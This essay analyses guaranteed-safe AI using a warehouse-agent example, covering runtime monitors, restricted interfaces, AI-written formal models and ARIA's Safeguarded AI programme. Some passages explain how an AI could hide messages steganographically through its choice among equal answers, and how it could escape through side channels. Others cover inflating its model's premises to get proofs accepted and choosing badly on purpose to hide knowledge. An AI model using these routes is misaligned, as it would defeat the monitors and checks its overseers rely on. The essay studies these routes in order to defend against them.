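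Imprecise sensors add to the delay. If each speed reading may be wrong by 0.1 metres per second, the monitor may need 0.4 seconds to detect reliably that the brakes are too weak, and the robot travels about 0.7 metres in that time. Mitsch and Platzer extend ModelPlex to cover such errors, as well as motors that don't follow commands exactly, by allowing a range around each value. The problem is harder when nobody can measure the variables that determine whether the model is accurate. No sensor on the robot measures the floor's grip, for instance, so the monitor has to infer it from changes in speed.

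### What monitoring can't fix

Some variables can't even be inferred. If a supplier reads "We have another offer at 40 euros a unit" and draws a false conclusion, no sensor in the warehouse records that conclusion. Similarly, a monitor could detect that a price jumped after the agent's order, but it couldn't determine whether the order caused the jump.

Other acts can't be undone. Once the agent has sent a letter or signed a contract, a fallback controller can only prevent the next one. The owner can sometimes delay the act, for example by holding every letter for an hour. During that hour the letter can still be stopped, like a command that hasn't reached the motors yet. But the delay only helps if somebody can discover the problem in that time, and a problem that shows up only in the supplier's reaction can't be discovered until the letter has gone.

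A fallback controller also needs a safe state to go to. Mehmood and colleagues give the examples of a car pulling over and a drone flying to the nearest emergency landing site. Fast fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so they suggest flying them in circles that don't cross until a person can intervene. This counts as permanently safe only if the model leaves out fuel. In a medicine warehouse, the fallback controller would have to keep running the chillers and reordering stock. A market may have no safe state, since even a trading halt can make people rush to sell.

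A runtime monitor and fallback controller can reduce the harm that follows if the model is unsound, which a better proof cannot do. If the chance of an unsound model is 1%, preventing 95% of that harm would lower the limit on this part of the risk from 1% to 0.05%. That 95% figure would have to come from testing, however, and an optimising agent might find the failures that the monitor and fallback miss. Hatfield-Dodds considers monitoring pointless for anyone with a real guarantee, because it is needed only if the model may be wrong.

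Some supporters of formal methods have stopped promising a guarantee. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025) compares verification to a slice of Swiss cheese, one layer of defence with holes that other layers have to cover. The holes include mismatches between the specification and the world, as well as side channels, routes that the specification doesn't mention, such as the timing leaks that the seL4 theorem excluded. According to the same source, Omohundro would rather try to close the gap between the specification and the world than rely fully on layers.

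### Restricting what the agent can touch

The simplest restriction is an approved list, like the one Omohundro proposed for DNA synthesis machines. The owner might let the agent order only from 30 suppliers and a catalogue of 2,000 items, with at most 500 units per order. Software can check every order against these limits exactly. The owner then has to model the effects of only the permitted orders, although somebody still has to judge which suppliers and items belong on the list.

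*beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* describes a stricter approach, a narrow interface that lets an AI affect the world only through code it has proven to meet a specification. This suits pure functions, which compute an output from an input and do nothing else. For instance, the agent could write a function that turns stock levels into order quantities and prove that the total never exceeds the budget. The post expresses far less optimism about code that acts directly on the outside world. It also says that an arbitrarily intelligent AI could probably escape through a side channel, so the approach depends on AI systems becoming superhuman at writing proofs before they become that dangerous.

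The owner can also limit how long the agent runs before the verifier must approve it again, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Shorter periods are easier to verify but leave less time for verification. If it takes 40 minutes to verify the plan for the next hour, the agent can work without a break, but if it takes 15 minutes to verify the plan for the next ten, the agent is idle for a third of the time.

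Developers of automated vehicles also restrict the conditions, validating a vehicle for certain weather, roads and light, and it should drive itself only within those limits. Zou explains in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026) that the vehicle must keep checking whether its assumptions about visibility, sensors and road conditions still hold. It must also assess how any change affects safety, which takes more than accurate prediction. A model may have learned that collisions are more common in fog, but the vehicle needs an estimate of how its own risk changes as the fog thickens.

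The warehouse's owner could similarly let the robots move only when sensors report a dry floor. The proof would no longer have to cover wet floors, but safety would depend on the sensors detecting water anywhere a robot might drive and on the robots stopping before they reach it.

### Requiring a unique answer

An AI that may choose between several correct answers can use its choice to send a hidden message, perhaps to another AI system. Hiding messages in innocent-looking material is called steganography. If 1,024 delivery schedules are equally good, the agent can convey ten bits of information by choosing one, and 100 such choices could convey about 125 characters of text.

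Ammann's requirement of a provably unique answer would reduce this to at most one bit per schedule. The owner can often make the answer unique by adding a rule for ties, such as taking whichever of the cheapest schedules comes first alphabetically. But the proof is harder to find because it has to rule out every alternative, and 20 deliveries can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways.

Information can also leak in other ways. A theorem usually has many proofs, so the checker should discard the proof. The system should also release answers at fixed times, or the AI could send a message through its delays. Even with these precautions, 480 answers in a shift could convey 480 bits. If uniqueness is impractical, Ammann would accept an upper limit on how much information the AI's choice can carry.

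Even when a problem has only one correct answer, that answer can be harmful. For example, if the cost formula includes packing but leaves out upkeep, the only correct roster is the one that schedules no upkeep.

### A bet on an unpickable lock

In *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro proposed projects that could show what provable safety can achieve. One was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it mechanically. Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would try, or that the attempt would fail, and offered to bet on it because he thought the project captured the wider disagreement so well. A co-author of the 2024 framework accepted, and staked $1,000 against his $10,000. They agreed on these terms:

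- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design that covers mechanical picking and made at least three physical copies.
- If the locks exist, he loses if experts have made credible attempts to pick one by the end of 2027 and failed. He wins if someone succeeds.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys that attackers can't defeat, and attackers may study it in advance.
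- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or if nobody makes a credible attempt to pick one, each side gives half its stake to charity.

Ignoring the neutral outcome, the co-author needed about a 9% chance of winning to break even. The co-author later commented that the chance was below 10%, because no relevant project combining physical and digital security had started in the previous six months, but did not concede. The first deadline is almost three months away. If Hatfield-Dodds wins then because nobody has built the lock, that will be evidence that such projects attract little effort, but only weak evidence that they are impossible.

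The proof would also depend on what counts as picking. One reader asked about a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts. Omohundro replied that every security proof is relative to a stated class of attackers, and that he would like to rule out such devices too. Lockpickers succeed because the part of an ordinary lock they can touch reveals information about the correct key, so he would physically separate the part that senses the key's pattern from the part that checks it.

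Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) reports that someone defeated a supposedly unpickable lock. Nothing suggests that anyone had formally verified the lock, so it has no bearing on the bet, but the article's readers disagreed in much the same way about what "unpickable" means. One argued that operating any lock causes some difference that an attacker with good enough equipment could measure from outside. Another replied that unpickable locks do exist if we limit the attacker's effort.

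### How much useful work is left

A lock is a very restricted domain. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's explanation of Dalrymple's plan asked how anyone could use the plan to run a superhumanly efficient factory that makes robots. The commenter found it implausible that such a factory could be provably safe, and regarded running one as a minimum requirement for AI systems to be useful. The commenter also asked how the plan would allow for household robots, software that people run on their own computers, and AI-designed objects. Hatfield-Dodds set a similar exercise for a biology laboratory, where the specification would have to block unsafe outcomes without blocking the biologist Kevin Esvelt's research.

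Monitors and restrictions could cover part of a robot factory. Fences, speed limits and emergency stops work for assembly machines as they do for warehouse robots, and a stopped production line is usually safe. The finished robots are a bigger problem, because they leave the restricted domain and their safety then depends on their software and on the people around them. Engineers could prove that the factory builds only approved designs. But an AI that kept improving the designs would then have to wait for people to approve each one, and much of the extra efficiency might come from those improvements.

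The critic wanted supporters to test the plan early with small prototypes, and expected these to fail. One of the explanation's two writers later said the main reason for not recommending such plans to policymakers was that there were no prototypes. ARIA has since invited proposals for prototypes, including some set in video games.

Restrictions cost something even when they work, as the three tasks of the warehouse agent show.

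| Task | Possible restriction | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Steering robots | Every plan must end in a safe stop | Speed, and time spent on false alarms |
| Buying stock | Approved suppliers and a cap of 500 units | New suppliers and large bulk discounts |
| Writing to suppliers | Fixed templates filled from company records | Negotiation |

The first loss may be small, but the third removes most of the reason for using an AI to write the letters. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that verified software will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so somebody still has to deal with the risks of those tasks. Omohundro holds that an AI should not act in a dangerous setting unless it can prove its plan safe. A reader of *Provably Safe AI* replied that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly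 be "cripplingly uncompetitive". If so, a company that followed the rule voluntarily would lose business to companies that didn't, so the rule would probably need to be law.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that the restrictions would last. Someone can turn a tool that only answers questions into an agent by writing a loop that repeatedly asks for the best next action and carries it out. Omohundro doesn't dispute this. He thinks even models small enough to run on a phone may become dangerous, and concludes that people should secure the infrastructure such agents could attack.

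Ammann responds to the worry about usefulness by arguing that the domains can be narrow if there are many of them. Each application would have its own model and limits, and engineers would reuse the process for building them. She expects the greatest early benefit from securing critical infrastructure, which would be valuable even if nobody ever verified an agent that negotiates. This seems a sensible goal, but separate guarantees do not automatically combine. The warehouse's proof might assume that a supplier responds to orders as its human staff always have, while the proof for the supplier's agent makes the same assumption about the warehouse. Both assumptions would become false once the two agents started trading with each other.

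## Whether AI systems can build the formal models

If every application needs its own model, someone has to write many models. Ammann expects AI systems to do much of that work, which consists of four jobs. AI has changed some of these jobs far more than others, largely because mistakes in those jobs are much easier to detect.

| Job | Example from the warehouse | What can reveal a mistake |
|---|---|---|
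| Writing the model | Robots always brake at 2 metres per second squared or more | Engineers who know the site |
| Writing the specification | No robot moves within a metre of a person | The people whose wishes it should express |
| Finding the proof | A robot that reacts at 4.3 metres stops in time | A proof checker |
| Checking that the model fits the world | Nothing makes the real brakes weaker than the model says | Tests, monitoring and accidents |

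### Finding proofs

AI systems have improved fastest at finding proofs. Ammann's 2025 post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reported that success on miniF2F, a set of formally stated problems from school, university and olympiad mathematics, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. By April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported 88.9%. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean, although people had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

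AI systems can also write programs together with their proofs. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues published a test in which language models receive a formal specification and must write a program that provably meets it. They reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. Ten AI agents wrote and verified a larger example, the compression library lean-zip.

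Much of this progress is due to proof checkers, which can mark millions of an AI's attempted proofs without human help. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with ARIA, the British research agency that funds his programme, Dalrymple adds that such a checker would be much harder for an AI to trick than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The faults in Lean show that cheating is still possible, but repairing a checker benefits everyone who uses it.

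### A valid proof about the wrong brakes

Suppose an AI has to prove that a robot driving at 2 metres per second stops within one metre. If v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate, then

$$\text{stopping distance} = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With the earlier reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking rate of 2, the robot needs 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 metres to stop. The claim is false, so the checker rejects every proof of it. But if the AI also writes the model, it can enter a braking rate of 4. The stopping distance becomes 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 metres, which makes the claim true in the model, so the checker correctly accepts the proof.

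The braking rate is a premise, so the checker does not test it. Developers who reward an AI for every accepted proof may therefore unintentionally teach it to write models that are too optimistic. Dalrymple's point about tricking the checker holds only while someone other than the AI controls the premises.

### Translating what people want

Autoformalisation is machine translation from ordinary language into a formal language that a proof checker accepts. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) distinguishes the question of what it would take for the original and its translation to mean the same thing from the question of how to test whether they do. Neither question has a general answer, because ordinary language is ambiguous and formal languages usually can't express everything in the original.

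For example, suppose the owner writes, "The agent never orders more than 500 units." An AI might translate this as "every order contains at most 500 units", which engineers can prove for software that caps each order. But if the owner meant 500 units a day, two orders of 300 units in one day break the owner's rule and satisfy the formal one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out that common checks can catch a false statement but can't distinguish a true statement with the wrong meaning from the intended one. Proving the translation doesn't help either, because *SemantEq* (2026) notes that Lean's kernel doesn't check what the original sentence meant.

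Researchers now measure this problem separately. *MathAtlas* (2026), a test that uses graduate-level mathematics, counts a translation as correct only if it compiles (the proof software accepts it as well formed) and has the same meaning as its source. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) compare individual phrases. Their test contains 460 pairs of informal and formal statements, with 4,982 labelled links between phrases, and they found such links hard to recover when the meaning depends on context. For example, "units" in the owner's rule could mean boxes or pallets of boxes, and only the catalogue would show which.

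When people already have a formal version they trust, software can sometimes prove that a new translation is equivalent to it. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) describes this method but studies the harder case where no trusted version exists, as with the warehouse owner's rule. Some developers use another language model to judge whether a translation is faithful, and *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) tests how reliable such automatic evaluation is. Two AI systems could also translate the rule independently and look for a case where their translations disagree. An order of 300 units followed by another 300 would expose the ambiguity if only one system had chosen a daily limit, but not if both had made the same mistake.

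*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies translation to the oversight of AI agents. In its example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel booked from the day the flight lands. The agent spends $750 but books the hotel from 15 March, the day before the flight lands. A language model turns the user's requirements into Dafny conditions and answers simple factual questions about what the agent did. A solver then combines the answers and finds that the dates break the rule.

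This improved on language models that judged the agents directly by 16.6% on average. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter judge detected deception by 72-billion-parameter agents more than 90% of the time. The reference verdicts came from three other AI models, one of which also served as the judge in the main comparison, so the scores don't show how often people would agree with the verdicts. Only the final step is a matter of proof rather than opinion, although Zhou and colleagues describe the result that way. For the letter about another offer at 40 euros, a language model would still have to decide whether that offer was for the same cardboard. If it decided wrongly, the solver would draw valid conclusions from a false premise.

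### Writing a model of a system

Some of the best evidence about AI-written models concerns TLA+, a formal language in which engineers describe the states a computer system can be in and the steps between them. A program called TLC then explores every reachable state and checks for violations. Engineers call this description a specification, but in this report's terms it is mostly a world model of a software system. Amazon has used the method to find subtle bugs in its storage systems.

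Language models are still bad at writing formal models. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 language models on 205 specifications. The highest rates were 26.6% for valid syntax and 8.6% for passing the TLC model checker. On *TLA+-Bench* (2026), the strongest language model was correct 16% of the time, or 26% when it was given the names that the checker would look for. Open models were correct at most 1% of the time.

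These percentages are rough. When *TLA+-Bench* regraded the same answers under different rules, the share marked correct fell from 10.0% to 1.7%. Scores can also be too high because the test material comes from public repositories, which *ALIAS* (2026) warns the language models may have seen in training. The scores are low partly because few TLA+ examples exist, so they may rise quickly if developers train models on more examples.

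AI systems seem to build formal models better when they start from a program instead of a description. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026), the best system's first attempt at a TLA+ model ran in TLC 51.75% of the time. In *SysMoBench* (2025), AI-written models of real software reproduced known bugs in five systems. The best performers in these two tests, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, so current systems may do considerably better.

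*SysMoBench* also found that language models sometimes imitated a classic textbook model and missed details of the system they were meant to describe. This would be dangerous in a warehouse, where a textbook model might leave out hazards such as wet floors. Checking the model against a list of safety properties might not expose the omission, because leaving out hazards makes those properties easier to satisfy. Engineers can compare a model of software with the source code, which describes nearly everything the program can do. A warehouse has no source code, so they would have to compare the model with what happens on the floor.

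### What a capable agent must have learned

An agent that runs the warehouse well has presumably learned a lot about it, so engineers might extract its knowledge instead of writing a model from scratch. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that this is possible if the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent must also have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other.

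The agent must also be good at many goals, including sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as fetching a pallet, then charging, then returning to the dock. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's choices alone then determine an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state. The error of that estimate is at most

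$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose we want to know how often a robot gets through a junction without waiting. We give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: the robot gets through without waiting at least k times in 100 attempts, or fewer than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of these options. A competent agent will tend to choose the likelier one, so as k rises, its choice eventually switches to the second. The value of k at which it switches shows roughly how often the robot gets through without waiting.

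If the true chance is 90%, the agent handles sequences of 101 sub-goals, and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 4.5 percentage points of the true chance. That accuracy is useful for planning but less so for safety. For a 1-in-1,000 event, the permitted error is 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the event's chance, so the extracted model could assign the event a probability of zero. For a one-in-a-million event, the permitted error is smaller than the event's chance only if the agent can handle more than 2.2 million sub-goals in a row. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn rare transitions, but safety proofs often depend on them.

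They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have a world model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, all their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The average error of the extracted models still fell as the agents mastered longer goals, which suggests that the method can work even when that assumption doesn't hold. But a model with a low average error can still have a large error in the one transition that matters.

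The theorem supports Dalrymple and colleagues' argument that an AI that reliably carried out complicated plans would show that accurate world models are possible. Richens and colleagues also suggest using extracted models to make agents safer, but the practical obstacles are large. Twenty robots on a floor of 1,000 squares already have about 10⁶⁰ possible arrangements, so nobody could extract or read the full table of probabilities. Someone also has to list the states first, and if the list omits whether the floor is wet, the agent can't be asked about it.

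### Why an extracted model can share the agent's errors

The main theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. Richens and colleagues also give a version for an agent that acts nearly optimally according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, including any mistakes in it.

If the agent learned about braking only on dry floors, it will choose as if robots always stop quickly, and the extracted model will contain the same error. A verifier that uses this model will approve the dangerous plan that the agent considered safe. The verifier can still catch an error in the agent's planning, but it can't catch a false assumption that the plan and the model share. An agent could also hide what it knows by deliberately choosing badly when questioned, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

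An agent that handles new goals well won't necessarily handle a changed warehouse well either. According to Richens and colleagues, an agent can pursue new goals optimally without knowing which of two simultaneous conditions causes the other. For example, it might know that damp air and weak braking occur together without knowing whether a dehumidifier would improve the braking, which the owner would need to know before buying one.

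### Learned models and models people can read

Ammann wants AI to help write explicit models. People can read such a model and object to a particular line, although a learned model can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down. An AI assistant could draft part of a model, suggest edits, search scientific papers for hypotheses, and point out surprising cases that the model allows. She opposes automating the whole job because an AI's mistakes or deliberate deception could then enter the model unnoticed.

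Engineers could also use a learned model to look for faults in an explicit one. If a network trained on camera recordings predicts that robots sometimes slide for three metres, and the explicit model rules this out, the engineers know which line of the explicit model to check. They could do this without having to trust the learned model. The method would still miss anything absent from the recordings, such as the effect of a heating schedule that the agent hasn't tried yet.

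Reading the explicit model may become the slowest part of the process. If AI systems write 100,000 lines and an auditor can properly examine 200 an hour, one audit takes 500 hours, or about 12 working weeks. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis for the ARIA programme she now directs, Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on specifications and assumptions. She wants tools that point people to hidden assumptions and unusual cases, so that a small team can audit the work of many agents. Such tools would help more with badly written lines than with missing ones.

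### Would the help come too late?

Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but argues that the hardest work comes earlier, in modelling and specification. He thinks an AI as good as a human expert wouldn't help much with that work, because experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain scanning without producing the models such proofs would need. He thinks that only a superintelligence could help substantially, if anything could, and that its help would come too late to protect anyone from dangerous AI.

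Ammann replies that the help she has in mind resembles the coding assistants people already use. She cites WorldCoder, a system in which a language model writes a program that describes its environment and revises it as it gains experience. Omohundro adds that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, and that engineering disciplines already have models and rules for safe design, which some researchers are writing in Lean. In 2024 he cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026, and he expected safety applications to follow.

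The progress in machine proofs supports Ammann and Omohundro, since it hasn't required a superintelligence. The TLA+ results fit Dickson's view that modelling would lag behind, although they may partly reflect a shortage of examples. His argument about expert hours is strongest where knowledge is missing, as with a new virus. The physics of a robot's brakes is known, and the scarce resource is engineers' time, which AI can supply. But somebody or something still has to measure how slippery a particular floor gets on a cold morning, because an AI can't learn that from books.

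A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought most of the plan would need AI so advanced that the plan would no longer matter, but that the part about improving software security was worth keeping. ARIA's programme has since moved in a similar direction.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is probably the largest practical test of these ideas so far. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £59 million. The programme began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director and will run until the end of 2027. Its original aim was to show that a powerful AI could do valuable work if a "gatekeeper" passed on only the outputs that came with a safety proof. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only in that way.

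The first plan, which the archived funding calls in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describe, had three parts:

- Mathematicians and programmers would create languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, including one by Vanessa Kosoy, and asked for methods that could "soundly over approximate" a wide range of domains.
- A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning the gatekeeper needed.
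- Other teams would apply the gatekeeper to areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had cancelled the machine-learning part. The £18 million went to the tools instead. Dalrymple said every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought commercial development would soon supply many of the abilities he had planned to fund, and that he would probably have selected none of the applicants.

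ARIA then dropped the planned second round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had wanted to show that a gatekeeper was a safer way to release powerful AI than a general chat service. ARIA said rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann also wrote in the 2026 thesis that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient. Dalrymple had also justified the change on the grounds that society may have less time to prepare for AI and that information technology projects produce results sooner.

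None of these reasons is that grids or clinical trials proved too hard to model, so the change of course isn't evidence that they are. But cancelling the second round also removed the programme's best chance of showing that they can be modelled. The preference for quick results is consistent with the earlier evidence that physical models take longer to build and test. Some of the original work continues, including a project on pharmaceutical supply chains that resembles the warehouse. Its team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and begun working with companies. ARIA hasn't yet reported a safety guarantee for an operating supply chain.

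Cybersecurity suits verification because much of what has to be modelled is already code. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and similar sites. An earlier American military programme, HACMS, had shown that verified components, including seL4, could withstand sustained attacks, even in a crewed helicopter. ARIA's 2026 funding call, which closed on 1 July, sought some teams to build and verify critical components and others to attack them. The attackers can test the assumptions behind the proofs.

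The thesis still includes the wider ambition that the new languages should handle continuous motion, probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, and be able to state limits on harm compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The owner's price bound has this form, so the toolkit could make it easier to state, but someone would still have to establish λ.

According to Ammann's thesis, verification may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness in models of epidemics, the climate and whole economies. A consistent model doesn't contradict itself, which is worth checking when many teams contribute parts to a large model. But a model in which the price of cardboard never changes is also consistent, and in that model the agent could buy any amount without breaking the 1% bound.
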